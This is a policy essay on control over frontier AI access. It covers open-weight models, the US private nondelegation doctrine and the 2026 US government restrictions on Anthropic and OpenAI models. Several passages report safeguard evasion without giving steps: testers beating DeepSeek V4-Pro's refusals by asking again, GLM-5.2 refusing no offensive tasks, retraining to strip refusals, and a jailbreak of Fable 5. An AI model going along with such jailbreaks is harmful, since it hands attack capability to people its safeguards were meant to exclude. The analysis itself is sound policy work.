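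In the same model, however, the time gap grows every year, and after ten years the meek developer has only reached the level that the leader passed almost five years earlier. The argument is therefore that a long lag will eventually matter little, because the older AI model will be nearly as good. That is plausible for drafting a letter, but much less so for finding a flaw before an attacker does, where a slightly better model may succeed and a slightly worse one fail.

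Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge this exception for contests between adversaries. They are also unsure whether their result holds when models learn by trial and error or from data they generate, because such models can go beyond imitating human text. Developers now rely heavily on both methods. Interconnects similarly argues that, in the market, the best closed models keep making new, more valuable tasks possible, and open models have to catch up again.

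The theory doesn't fit today's open-weight developers very well. Moonshot spends far more than $1,000 on a model, and its lag behind Anthropic depends on money, chips, talent and perhaps copying, none of which the formula predicts.

### Who can run an open-weight model?

Anyone may download Kimi K3, but few people can run it. *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* gives its size as 2.8 trillion parameters, and according to Forkast the files take up 1.4 terabytes, about ten times the memory of an Nvidia H200 data-centre chip. People with ordinary computers have to use smaller models, which Epoch AI found in August 2025 took up to a year to match frontier models.

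Most users therefore rent a large open model from a company that hosts it. Renting is cheap. AISI estimated that one long simulated attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, and about $85 with the closed Claude models it used for comparison. A host can monitor its customers and turn them away, just as a closed developer can. But many companies can host the same open model, so a user whom one host refuses can more easily find another.

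An open-weight model's licence affects how many companies can host it. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, which allows commercial use, according to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 is stricter. TechInformed reports that some businesses selling access to the model need a separate agreement with Moonshot, but companies using it only internally do not. Moonshot therefore has some control over who can offer Kimi K3, and so over how easily people without their own hardware can use it.

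### Open-weight developers make safety decisions too

Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data before it released the weights. The company says this made the model worse at hacking (Constantin, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, 2026). AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) connects the decision to growing fears about AI-powered attacks.

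A closed developer can block hacking requests from the public and still help a vetted security team. Moonshot's method weakens the model for everyone who downloads it, including defenders. Saxe points out that a user with suitable data and enough computing power could retrain the model to recover some of the lost ability. That is easier for a state than for a small company.

In August, Z.ai gave selected security partners access to GLM-5.3 in controlled environments, much as Anthropic had done with Mythos Preview. It held back the weights while it completed safety work, according to Abdullahi in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. Until it released the weights, Z.ai was a gatekeeper in the same sense as Anthropic or OpenAI.

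American companies that want an alternative to closed models currently depend on Chinese developers' decisions to publish their model weights. Fortune (2026) reports that Cursor built one of its coding agents with Kimi, and that the delivery company DoorDash uses Kimi for some of its simpler work. Moonshot, which develops Kimi, can't take back the models these companies already have, but it could stop publishing new ones. The leading American open model, Amazon's Ergo, is about three months further behind the frontier than Kimi K3.1 Pro.

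Closed developers may also have some influence over this competition. According to The Decoder, Kimi K3's weak results on cyber exploits support Washington's accusation that Moonshot distilled Anthropic's Fable. This inference would make sense if Fable's classifiers had kept most hacking answers out of any copied material. If open models depend on distillation, every improvement in Anthropic's defences against it also weakens a limit on Anthropic's power.

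Congress could weaken that limit further. By September, Washington had "debated a ban and declined it", as Mozilla put it. But in November, the Republican chairs of two House committees recommended barring Chinese open-weight models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. The chairs consider the models a security risk and also want to build up American alternatives. Hospitals and defence contractors would have to comply with a restriction like this, while criminals could keep using downloaded copies. Until American open models catch up, law-abiding organizations would be more dependent on the closed developers.

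### Can anyone undo an open release?

The main argument against open-weight models as a check on developers is that their release cannot be undone. AISI argues that once the weights are public, a developer can no longer add a classifier, ban users or withdraw the model, and the risk of misuse is "persistent and irreversible".

The safeguards that remain inside an open model are weak. DeepSeek's V4-Pro sometimes refused AISI's security tasks, but the testers got past its refusals by asking again. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes tests by the nonprofit SaferAI in which GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks. Even if a developer trained a model to refuse more, a user with the weights could often reverse this with further training.

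How much harm follows is harder to judge. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, revisits his argument from a few weeks earlier that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos had come out as an open-weight model in April. He had pointed out that GLM-5.3 was about as capable, and that there was little sign of damage more than a month after its release. A wave of serious vulnerabilities in widely used software, which people called "Black October", then followed. Lambert still largely stands by his argument but is nervous about it, and he no longer thinks "fine" describes what he expects to be an expensive period of adjustment.

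Neither side can draw a firm conclusion from what happened in October. Many of the reports concerned flaws that people had found and were fixing, which is what defenders hope to see, and Lambert doesn't show that open models were responsible for the attacks. GLM-5.3 scored slightly below Mythos Preview on Epoch AI's measure and came out months later, after Glasswing's members had begun patching. Its release therefore shows little about what a release in April would have done, before anyone had time to prepare.

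Nobody can recall an open model once its weights are released. This permanence worries AISI, but it also makes the model useful against a gatekeeper. If Moonshot could cancel every copy of Kimi, Kimi's users would depend on Moonshot just as Claude's users depend on Anthropic. Nobody can protect researchers and small companies from being cut off without also protecting attackers.

Open-weight developers can still choose when to release a model. If the developer in the patching example waited until day 120, organizations with early access would finish patching before attackers got the model. But closed developers would keep their lead for another month, and the organizations they had excluded would be no safer, because those organizations would still start patching on the day attackers got the model.

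## Can US law rely on developers' own gatekeeping?

Developers can't stop people from running open-weight models, but a legislature could give developers' decisions about closed models the force of law. It could require developers to follow their own safety plans, protect developers that a private body certifies, or bar all companies from serving a user whom one has refused. Any of these would spare the government from building all the expertise itself, but would also give private companies part of the government's job.

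The private nondelegation doctrine limits how far US law can rely on developers' own gatekeeping. The Congressional Research Service's *The Private Nondelegation Doctrine* (2026) explains that the government may not give a private party unsupervised governmental power. The government may use private help only if the helper is subordinate to an agency with "authority and surveillance" over its work.

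The doctrine restricts governments, not developers acting on their own. When Anthropic turns down an applicant for its Cyber Verification Program, it relies on its ownership of the model, not on power delegated by Congress, so the applicant can't use the doctrine to get in. A framework that developers join voluntarily, like the federal government's, is also harder to challenge than a law that binds people to a developer's decision.

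Scholars have written little about how the doctrine applies to AI. Work on frontier models and the Constitution has focused more on free speech and government licensing. Lawyers therefore have to reason from cases about the coal industry, railroads, telephone subsidies and horse racing.

### How the Supreme Court built the doctrine

*Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936) concerned a law that let the largest coal producers set working hours and wages for their smaller rivals. If the producers of more than two thirds of the country's coal agreed on maximum hours with the representatives of more than half the miners, other producers had to accept those hours or pay a heavy tax. Similar agreements set minimum wages within each district.

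The Supreme Court called this "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form" because the law gave power to private businesses whose interests could conflict with their competitors'. The Court held that the law violated the smaller producers' right to due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair treatment before the government takes someone's liberty or property. It has not since struck down a federal law for delegating power to private parties.

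Congress rewrote the coal law, and in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal Co. v. Adkins* (1940) the Court upheld the new version. Boards of coal producers still proposed minimum prices, but a federal commission could approve, reject or change them. The producers were as self-interested as before, but they no longer made the final decision.

*Department of Transportation v. Association of American Railroads* (2015) concerned whether Amtrak, the national passenger railway, was private. Congress had let Amtrak and a federal agency jointly write punctuality standards, which put pressure on the freight railways whose tracks Amtrak uses. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck down this arrangement as a delegation of power to a private company. The Supreme Court disagreed that Amtrak was private, because the government had created it, controlled its board and supervised its budget.

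In 2016 the D.C. Circuit ruled against the Amtrak arrangement again, this time because due process forbids a self-interested body to regulate its competitors, even if it is part of the government. Two years later the court allowed the standards, but without the clause that would have let an arbitrator overrule the federal agency. A law that gave Anthropic power over other developers would face the same due process objection, and Anthropic couldn't escape the private nondelegation doctrine as Amtrak had, because the government doesn't appoint its board.

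The most recent decision, *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), makes it fairly easy for an agency to use private help. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) charges telephone companies to pay for service in areas that lack it. A private non-profit estimates how much money this requires, and the FCC uses the estimates to set the charge. The challengers complained that the FCC rubber-stamped them. The Court held that it was enough that the estimates "cannot go into effect without an agency's say-so, regardless of how freely given".

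### Who may enforce the rules?

Developers propose rules, monitor users and punish them. In cases about horse racing, courts currently disagree about whether a private body may do this kind of monitoring and punishment under federal law.

In 2020 Congress put a private non-profit, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, in charge of rules on doping and racetrack safety. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was supposed to oversee the Authority, but at first it could only check whether the rules were consistent with the law. When people objected to the rules about horseshoes, the FTC said it had no power to question the policy. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, struck down this arrangement in 2022. Congress then gave the FTC power to repeal or change any of the Authority's rules, and the courts accepted the new rulemaking arrangement.

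The FTC's oversight of enforcement didn't satisfy the Fifth Circuit. In *National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association v. Black*, decided on June 11, 2026, Duncan (2026) wrote for the court that the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority could investigate people, search their property, fine them and sue them without the FTC's approval. The FTC could review a fine later, but the penalty normally took effect at once, and the FTC had no part in the Authority's lawsuits. Duncan compared this to a city that lets car enthusiasts pull over speeding drivers and write tickets, where the enthusiasts would be enforcing the speed limit even if the mayor reviewed the fines.

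One of his examples is a vet who had left two buckets of a newly banned substance in his trailer. The Authority's investigators searched the trailer, and the vet got a $5,000 fine and a 14-month ban. An administrative law judge agreed with the penalty, and the FTC declined to review it.

The Sixth Circuit had upheld the same law in December 2025. The court thought the FTC had enough control because it could review every penalty from scratch and write rules limiting the Authority's investigations. The challengers had also attacked the whole law rather than a particular use of it, so they had to show that it could never operate constitutionally.

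The Justice Department agrees with the Sixth Circuit. Its *Brief for the Federal Respondents* (Sauer, Shumate and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a jockey who may have struck a horse too often. The Authority watches a video of the race and reaches a decision. The FTC can then watch the same video and decide for itself, so the Authority's decision is in effect only a recommendation.

This answer works well for a jockey's whip, because the FTC can correct the mistake, but it is much less convincing for the search of a trailer, which nobody can undo. Many of a developer's decisions are more like the search. For example, if a security team loses access to a model during an attack, it helps little for an agency to restore that access three months later.

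In August 2026, the government and the Authority asked the Supreme Court to review the Fifth Circuit's decision. The Congressional Research Service listed the petitions as pending on September 8. Unless the Supreme Court settles the disagreement, a federal law that lets developers act first and has an agency review them afterwards could be valid in Ohio and invalid in Texas.

Congress could lower the risk by copying how the securities industry is regulated. A private body called FINRA polices stockbrokers, but the Securities and Exchange Commission can enforce the rules itself, remove FINRA's directors for cause and take away its powers. Duncan thought these differences important, though he didn't decide whether FINRA's own role is constitutional.

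### Which limits apply to the states?

California and New York have passed the best-known American laws on frontier models, and much of the federal case law doesn't bind either state. In *The Myth of the Federal Private Nondelegation Doctrine*, Volokh doubts that a single federal doctrine exists. He separates three objections that judges tend to treat as one: Congress may have no right to give a power away, the recipient may have no right to hold it, or the recipient may use it unjustly. The Supreme Court applied one general test in *Consumers' Research*, but his distinction helps explain what a state may do.

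The separation-of-powers objection is that the US Constitution gives lawmaking to Congress and enforcement to the president, so neither can delegate its job to a company. This objection applies only to the federal government, because California's legislature doesn't get its powers from the US Constitution and so can't violate it by delegating them.

The Fourteenth Amendment binds the states to due process as well. In *Washington ex rel. Seattle Title Trust Co. v. Roberge* (1928), a trustee wanted to replace a home for elderly poor people with a larger one. Seattle required consent from the owners of two thirds of the property within 400 feet. The Supreme Court struck down the requirement because the neighbours could refuse for selfish or arbitrary reasons and nobody could review their decision. A state law that let one developer veto another's customers would have the same weakness.

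State constitutions also limit what legislatures can delegate to private bodies. New York law had let the Jockey Club, a private corporation, license racehorse owners, trainers and jockeys, and the club refused a licence to Jule Fink, an owner. In *Fink v. Cole* (1951), the state's highest court held that the legislature couldn't give a private club this power. California's courts are generally more permissive. They ask whether the legislature has made the basic policy choices itself and provided enough direction and safeguards for the decisions it delegates.

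Texas has the most detailed test for whether a state has given a private body too much power. The state had let a private foundation run by cotton growers charge other growers for wiping out the boll weevil, a beetle that destroys cotton. In *Texas Boll Weevil Eradication Foundation v. Lewellen* (1997), the Texas Supreme Court found that this gave the foundation too much power. The court set out eight questions for judging private bodies, including whether the state reviews their decisions and whether they have a financial interest in the outcome.

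### Four ways to use developers' gatekeeping

Most of these cases depend on whether a public body keeps real authority over the private party, preferably before that party's decisions take effect, and whether the private party gains power over its competitors. A law is probably safe under any of the tests if it preserves public authority and gives the private party no such power, but it is vulnerable under almost all of them if it does neither.

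| What the law does | Does a public body keep control? | Does a developer gain power over competitors? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes developers follow their own safety plans (SB 53, RAISE Act) | Yes, through the state's lawyers and the courts | No | Safe |
| Protects privately certified developers from lawsuits (SB 813) | Partly, by choosing the certifiers | Not if certifiers are independent | Probably safe |
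| Makes developers screen users by their own criteria | Very little | Yes, if rivals need their models | Doubtful |
| Bans everyone from serving a user whom one developer has listed | No | Yes | Probably invalid |

#### Following a plan the developer wrote

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety plan and follow it. The plan must explain how the developer tests for and reduces catastrophic risks, and how it protects its unreleased models from theft. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on January 1, 2027, is similar, with penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations.

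Under these laws, the state enforces rules that each developer writes only for itself. This is closer to enforcing a promise than to delegating power over other people to a company. Anthropic's plan doesn't bind OpenAI, and a court decides whether Anthropic has broken it.

A plan can still affect users, because the state can penalize a developer that promises to keep certain people away from a dangerous model and then lets them in. Those users are not much worse off legally, since the developer could have refused them anyway. The developer can also change its plan if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. This discretion makes SB 53 easier to defend in court but less useful as a restraint on developers, who can promise little or weaken their promises later.

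SB 53 also asks developers to explain how they take account of industry best practice. A stricter law might require every developer to follow the largest developers' practices, including any they adopt later. The largest developers would then be writing law for smaller ones, much as the coal producers did. A state could avoid most of this problem by reviewing and adopting a particular version of an industry standard.

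#### Protecting certified developers

SB 813, a bill introduced in California in 2025, proposed that the attorney general approve private organizations to certify AI models. Developers of certified models would get some protection if someone sued them over an injury or property damage. These organizations resemble the licensed private regulators that Hadfield and Clark recommend in *Regulatory Markets*.

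The certifier would have less power than the horseracing Authority because it couldn't search, fine or sue anyone. A developer could also go without a certificate and accept the ordinary risk of being sued. The attorney general could withdraw approval of a certifier, for example if the certifier lost its independence from the AI industry, but wouldn't have to approve each certificate.

Many American hospitals similarly qualify for Medicare, the federal health insurance program for older people, through accreditation by a private body. In *Cospito v. Heckler* (1984), psychiatric patients lost benefits after their hospital lost its accreditation. A federal appeals court rejected their argument that the law improperly delegated power to the private body, because the federal health secretary could review its decisions. SB 813 would be easier to defend if the attorney general could likewise review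 a disputed certificate.

People injured by a certified model have the most to lose. If the certificate only creates a presumption that the developer took reasonable care, an injured person can still prove otherwise, and a court makes the final decision. If the certificate bars the claim, the certifier has in effect decided that the person gets no compensation. Legislatures have wide power to change injury law, so courts might uphold the stronger version too, but it is the riskier choice.

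The bill would be much harder to defend if developers controlled the certifiers. Suppose a board of the largest developers refused to certify a new competitor. The competitor would face lawsuits from which its rivals were protected, and it would have a good due process argument. Its rivals might also face antitrust claims for jointly excluding it. The challengers in the horseracing case lost their due process claim because the law barred people with financial interests in racehorses from the Authority's board, and they couldn't show that any member was acting out of self-interest.

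#### Screening users by the developer's own criteria

A law might require developers to screen anyone who wants access to a model with dangerous abilities, but let the developers set the criteria. Anthropic and OpenAI already run such programs voluntarily, so lawmakers might see the law as requiring other developers to do the same.

The best argument for the law is that developers would be making private decisions, as they do now. The nursing homes in *Blum v. Yaretsky* (1982) depended on public money and had to follow detailed state rules. The Supreme Court held that their decisions to move patients were still private, because doctors and administrators made them by their own medical standards. A developer could similarly say that the state had told it to screen people but hadn't told it whom to refuse.

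Under such a law, a rejected applicant would face a legal barrier that isn't based on any public standard. A developer that could previously make an exception for a promising researcher who didn't meet its criteria might break the law by doing so. Banks also have to check their customers' identities, but federal rules set the minimum information they must collect.

The Texas test makes the weak points easier to see:

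| Question from *Boll Weevil* | Answer for a developer that sets its own criteria |
|---|---|
| Does the state meaningfully review its decisions? | No, unless the law adds a review |
| Are the people affected represented in the process? | No |
| Does it apply the rules to individuals as well as make them? | Yes, which counts against the law |
| Could its financial interests conflict with its public role? | Yes, especially when a rival applies |
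| Can it define crimes or impose criminal penalties? | Probably not, though the law might punish evasion |
| Is its power narrow in length, extent and subject? | It could be, if the law covers only a few dangerous abilities |
| Does it have special expertise? | Yes |
| Has the legislature given it adequate standards? | No |

Developers do well on expertise, but that is only one of the eight questions. Their conflict of interest is also real. Anthropic's restriction on AI development covers work that could help build "competing AI models". Under a screening law with no public criteria, Anthropic might present a refusal to help a competitor as compliance with a legal duty.

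A legislature could fix most of this fairly cheaply. An agency could publish minimum criteria, approve each developer's additions and hear appeals from applicants whom developers refuse. The law could also forbid developers to reject applicants for being competitors. Developers would still do nearly all the screening, but they would no longer set the rules alone.

#### Turning one developer's list into law

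The most extreme design would make a shared blocklist compulsory by barring every company from serving anyone a recognized developer had listed as dangerous. Even courts that tolerate much private regulation would probably strike it down.

In the earlier example of a firm with two possible suppliers, developer B could use this law to force developer A to drop the firm. If the ban also covered open-weight models hosted by other companies, the firm would lose more than the $3m it lost when A and B both refused. B would also take a customer from a competitor without offering a better product. B could do this alone, whereas the coal producers had to reach an agreement among themselves and with the miners.

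The law would fail the federal separation-of-powers test because no agency approves the listing before it takes effect. It would also be vulnerable to a due process challenge, because B competes with A and may compete with the firm. A state law would face the same due process objection, and in New York *Fink v. Cole* would be another obstacle. A right to appeal to an agency afterwards might help in the Sixth Circuit, but probably not in the Fifth.

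Congress could keep much of the effect of a developer's list by turning it into a recommendation to an agency. The agency would notify the accused person, hear a reply and then decide whether to impose the ban. In an emergency, it could impose the ban first and hold the hearing soon afterwards. The agency would need to see the developer's evidence, but an accused user might find it hard to challenge logs that only the developer held.

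After *Consumers' Research*, the agency could satisfy the separation-of-powers test even if it accepted nearly every recommendation. The government already makes comparable decisions when it adds companies to the Entity List, its trade blacklist. If the Commerce Department listed Alibaba for distillation, relying heavily on Anthropic's account of 29 million exchanges, the private nondelegation doctrine would probably not bar the listing, because the Department would have made the decision.

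## What happened when the US government took control of access?

Until June 2026, American developers decided for themselves who could use their models. Within a month, the US government had asked for early access to new models, ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreigners, and limited OpenAI's next release to a short list of customers. It used an executive order and existing export control powers rather than a new law. These events are some of the best evidence on whether a public gatekeeper would be less prone to capture than a private one.

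### The June 2 order

The order that set up the Gold Eagle clearinghouse also covered the release of frontier models. An earlier draft would have let the government examine them for 90 days, but critics objected that this would slow American developers in their race with China. Twelve days later, according to Lawfare, a legal affairs site, President Trump signed a version with a 30-day limit.

Under the White House order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether a model's hacking abilities make it a "covered frontier model". The director uses classified tests, so outsiders can't see the threshold. A developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days and work with officials to choose "trusted partners", who get the model before everyone else.

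Just Security points out that the 30-day review comes before a model's release to trusted partners, although press reports often described it as coming before public release. The order doesn't limit how long a model can stay with those partners, so the public might wait much longer than 30 days or never get it.

The order also told agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. Project Glasswing had mostly favoured large organizations, so this could have corrected a weakness in Anthropic's selection.

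All of this was formally voluntary. By its terms, the order did not authorize any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed it, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that it "gets the balance right". Lawfare attributed the companies' support partly to the fact that nobody had written the framework's terms yet. A company that cooperated early could presumably hope to influence them.

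### The June 12 directive

Ten days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter barring every foreign national from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those living in the United States and those employed by Anthropic.

Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 pm Washington time. It had 90 minutes to comply, according to Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), a court filing by a nonprofit that is suing for government records. The filing also says the Commerce Department had never before used export controls to restrict access to a model. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, presumably because it couldn't sort its users by nationality in 90 minutes. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* later advised AI companies to consider whether they needed nationality checks.

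The letter cited national security but gave no details of the concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic understood that officials had heard of a jailbreak for Fable 5. It reviewed a demonstration and found that the jailbreak had uncovered only a few minor, previously known flaws that other public models could also find. It argued that no developer has perfect safeguards, so the same standard would block the release of nearly all new frontier models.

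This is only Anthropic's side. The danger may also have been greater than the demonstration showed, because officials had reason to worry about what else a jailbreak might unlock in a Mythos-class model. The UK AI Security Institute had already made some progress towards a universal jailbreak. However, US officials had helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch, so they could have objected earlier.

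Export controls were also poorly suited to dealing with a jailbreak. They restrict foreigners' access, but an American criminal can use a jailbreak just as well as a foreign one. If Anthropic had been able to exclude only foreigners, every US citizen could still have exploited the supposed flaw, while the company's foreign engineers could not have used the model to help fix it. The Commerce Department probably chose export controls because it already had the power and could use it quickly.

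Legion LegalTech sued the government on June 23. Technology and security executives also wrote to Lutnick asking him to lift the controls and commit to an "open, scientific and transparent process" for such decisions, RUSI reports. Mythos 5 came back first, for trusted partners the government didn't name. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on June 30, 18 days after imposing them.

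### GPT-5.6 and its approved customers

While Fable 5 was still unavailable, two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology, asked OpenAI to limit the imminent release of its next model, GPT-5.6. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

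OpenAI complied on June 26. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the government had to approve each customer and that there were only about 20. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says the model would go first to partners "whose participation has been shared with the government", which sounds as if OpenAI chose the customers and told officials who they were. OpenAI had been showing officials the model for a month and had expected that it might need to stagger the release, but not that the government would have to approve each customer.

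Altman called the limited launch "bad news". OpenAI wrote that such a process shouldn't become the "long-term default", because it kept the best tools from users, companies, cyber defenders and partners abroad. People excluded from developers' own programs make much the same complaint. OpenAI said it was cooperating because that seemed the best way to reach a wide release within weeks. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had approved a wide release.

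Many observers concluded that the voluntary scheme was no longer voluntary. *What Should Be Done* (2026), which the think tank Foundation for American Innovation published on the day of the GPT-5.6 launch, called it a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". The liberal Center for American Progress reached a similar view in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, arguing that the directive against Anthropic was an implicit threat to every other developer.

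I think "licensing" fairly describes what happened to GPT-5.6, because a developer that has just watched a competitor lose its best models in 90 minutes can't treat a White House request as an ordinary one. But under a licensing law, developers would also know what they had to do to get a licence, and OpenAI had no published standard to meet.

### A secret framework and a list of trusted partners

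In mid-July, CNBC reported that the White House was deciding which organizations got new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Its two unnamed sources said that Anthropic's Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak now needed the government to approve their partner lists, according to Constantin's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*. The White House replied that participation was voluntary. The sources' account fits what had happened to GPT-5.6, though it doesn't show how often officials rejected a partner.

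Government approval added a gatekeeper alongside the developers. Under the June order, the government and the developers choose trusted partners together, so an organization that Anthropic turned down gained no right to appeal to the government. The government could also now reject an organization that Anthropic wanted to admit.

A White House official confirmed that the administration had finished its framework for reviewing models by its August 1 deadline, but gave no details (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The White House also wouldn't disclose who had seen the framework or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*).

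Some of the White House vetting plan's contents became public anyway. After officials met large technology companies on August 4, Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that the plan would not cover open-weight models. If the aim is to keep dangerous hacking abilities from attackers, this exemption leaves a gap, because open models reach the same abilities some months later. The government may have exempted them because it can't limit a model to trusted partners once anyone can download it.

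According to Gold (2026), in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*, officials showed the framework to selected technology companies but generally left out smaller developers and those that publish open models. Twenty-eight organizations, from the conservative-leaning Americans for Prosperity to the consumer group Public Citizen, wrote to Trump on September 9 asking him to publish the framework. In the letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), they accepted that the government might need to withhold some parts for national security, but argued that sharing the rules only with the largest companies could "enable regulatory capture" and entrench those companies' models.

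The nonprofit Protect Democracy had gone to court a week earlier to obtain the framework's text, its legal basis and the names of the participating companies. It argued that the June order classified only the tests, and that the framework itself didn't seem to be classified, since officials had already shown it to private companies. This is a strong argument against withholding the whole document. TechRadar reports that the White House has defended keeping parts of the evaluation secret. That defense could justify withholding the hacking tests, but not the rules for choosing trusted partners.

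Those rules matter to businesses because a trusted partner can use a new model before its competitors can. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* called membership "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America". Organizations that wanted to join Glasswing at least knew Anthropic's stated test, but by September the administration had not published its criteria or the names of its trusted partners.

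### Where things stood in December

Conner (2026) reported in *The Many Open Questions* that the framework was still unpublished on October 13, and that outsiders still didn't know which models it covered, who had access to it, or whether developers could share models with foreign governments. Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so the two sources are not independent.

By then the White House had begun a more public effort. On September 29, Trump and the heads of several AI companies announced a voluntary accord on safety controls. The accord includes audits and cybersecurity measures, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Gold's *White House's AI task force gets to work* (2026) reports that a government task force adopted its charter in October.

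In early December, the task force and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed on deadlines. By December 31, each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety, and announce a plan for technical controls. By the end of January, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aims to convene an independent board committee to review its compliance. The pledges are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

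None of these commitments covers who may use a model. In practice, developers seem to have regained some control over access since July, because the government has a formal role in only one of Anthropic's and OpenAI's current access tiers. Officials may still privately influence who is admitted to the others, but it is hard to say how much without the framework's text.

### Was this political capture?

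The most serious accusation is that the administration used its control over access to punish a company it disliked. The Commerce Department's directive shut down Anthropic's best models three months after the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply chain risk. The Center for American Progress makes the fullest case for suspicion, citing the administration's record of targeting its critics, but concedes that the action against Anthropic's models "may have been legitimate".

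EFF, a digital rights group, adds that other models had similar hacking abilities but faced only the voluntary scheme. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 is the most useful comparison, because the administration restricted it in the same month.

| | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| What the government did | Issued an export control directive | Made a request |
| When it acted | Three days after launch | Before launch |
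| Stated or reported reason | National security, apparently because of a jailbreak | Time to build a system for testing new models |
| Who had access at first | Nobody | About 20 partners |
| How long the restriction lasted | 18 days | About 12 days |

The GPT-5.6 restriction supports the security explanation, because an administration that only wanted to hurt Anthropic had no reason to hold back Anthropic's main competitor two weeks later. OpenAI got gentler treatment, but that could be because its model hadn't launched. Officials could prevent a release by asking, whereas millions of people already had access to Fable 5 when officials heard about the jailbreak.

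A better comparison would be a jailbreak of a competitor's model that was already on sale. Anthropic said that GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws that were found in the demonstration, and GPT-5.5 stayed available. This comparison is also imperfect because Fable 5 was a stronger model and its safeguards were blocking more capability.

The quick return of Anthropic's models also suggests that the government wasn't planning to ruin the company. The shutdown could still have been a warning, since even a short one could lead other developers to cooperate. Trump's comments make the decision look rather personal. RUSI reports that after the G7 summit in June, where he met executives from AI companies, he said Anthropic was no longer a national security threat. The Pentagon kept defending its label in court, so the administration had no consistent policy towards Anthropic.

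My best guess is that the government acted because it feared Mythos-class hacking, and that the earlier quarrel may have made it less patient with Anthropic. The public evidence doesn't show that officials invented the danger, but it doesn't rule out favouritism either, because the government published neither the evidence for the directive nor the standard Anthropic had failed to meet.

The Center for American Progress gives a hypothetical example of what secrecy could hide. The administration could make the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and refuse the Democratic National Committee. There is no sign that it has done this. But nothing in the published rules would prevent it, and the Democrats might not find out until after the vote.

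#### Did the framework favour large developers?

Large AI companies could also benefit from capture, as they saw the framework when smaller ones did not. Kristian Stout of the International Center for Law & Economics generally supports the June order but warned that its review process could favour established companies and give future administrations too much leverage over developers (*White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails*).

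Excluding smaller developers probably did them little immediate harm. The framework covers only the most capable models, which few small companies can afford to train, and it exempts open-weight models. The exclusion could hurt a smaller developer that later built a model close to the threshold and had to plan a launch around rules that only its larger competitors had read. Investors might also hesitate to fund such a company.

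OpenAI's objections make it hard to argue that the large developers wrote the rules for their own benefit. RUSI worries more about the government's influence over developers. Without a shared standard, each developer has to negotiate with the government alone, and officials can shape what it sells and to whom. RUSI adds that a company already labelled a supply chain risk has little leverage to refuse. The events of 2026 fit this account better than one in which the companies captured the government. OpenAI accepted a process it thought was wrong, and Anthropic apparently withheld models from British testers when the White House asked. Large developers could still gain from the arrangement because, according to RUSI, giving the government early access can help them win contracts.

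### Allied governments and the European alternative

The directive cut off allies as well as adversaries. A British hospital and a French bank lost Fable 5 when everyone else did, and they would have lost it under the letter's terms even if Anthropic had been able to keep serving Americans.

Allied governments objected less openly than OpenAI did. Leaders at the G7 summit met Amodei and other executives days after the directive, but RUSI reports that they didn't discuss it. Britain later lobbied successfully against Washington's request to hold models back from the UK AI Security Institute. RUSI describes wider European unease about relying on American companies that Washington can order to stop serving foreigners. Microsoft had already tried to calm similar fears by promising to go to court if any government ordered it to suspend its cloud services in Europe. Anthropic disagreed with the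 June directive but complied the same evening.

RUSI expects this unease to strengthen the case for European models and for open-weight ones, including China's. A group of British companies, including BAE Systems, has announced plans for a "fully sovereign frontier AI model". Europeans had worried about their dependence for years, so the directive is not the only reason for such plans, but it gave them a concrete example of what could go wrong.

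The European Union gives its officials access to frontier models differently. Under Article 91 of its AI Act, the European Commission can require a developer to hand over documents and information about a model. Article 92 lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. A request must include its legal basis, its purpose and a deadline. Under these rules, the Commerce Department would have had to give Anthropic more than an unexplained reference to national security.

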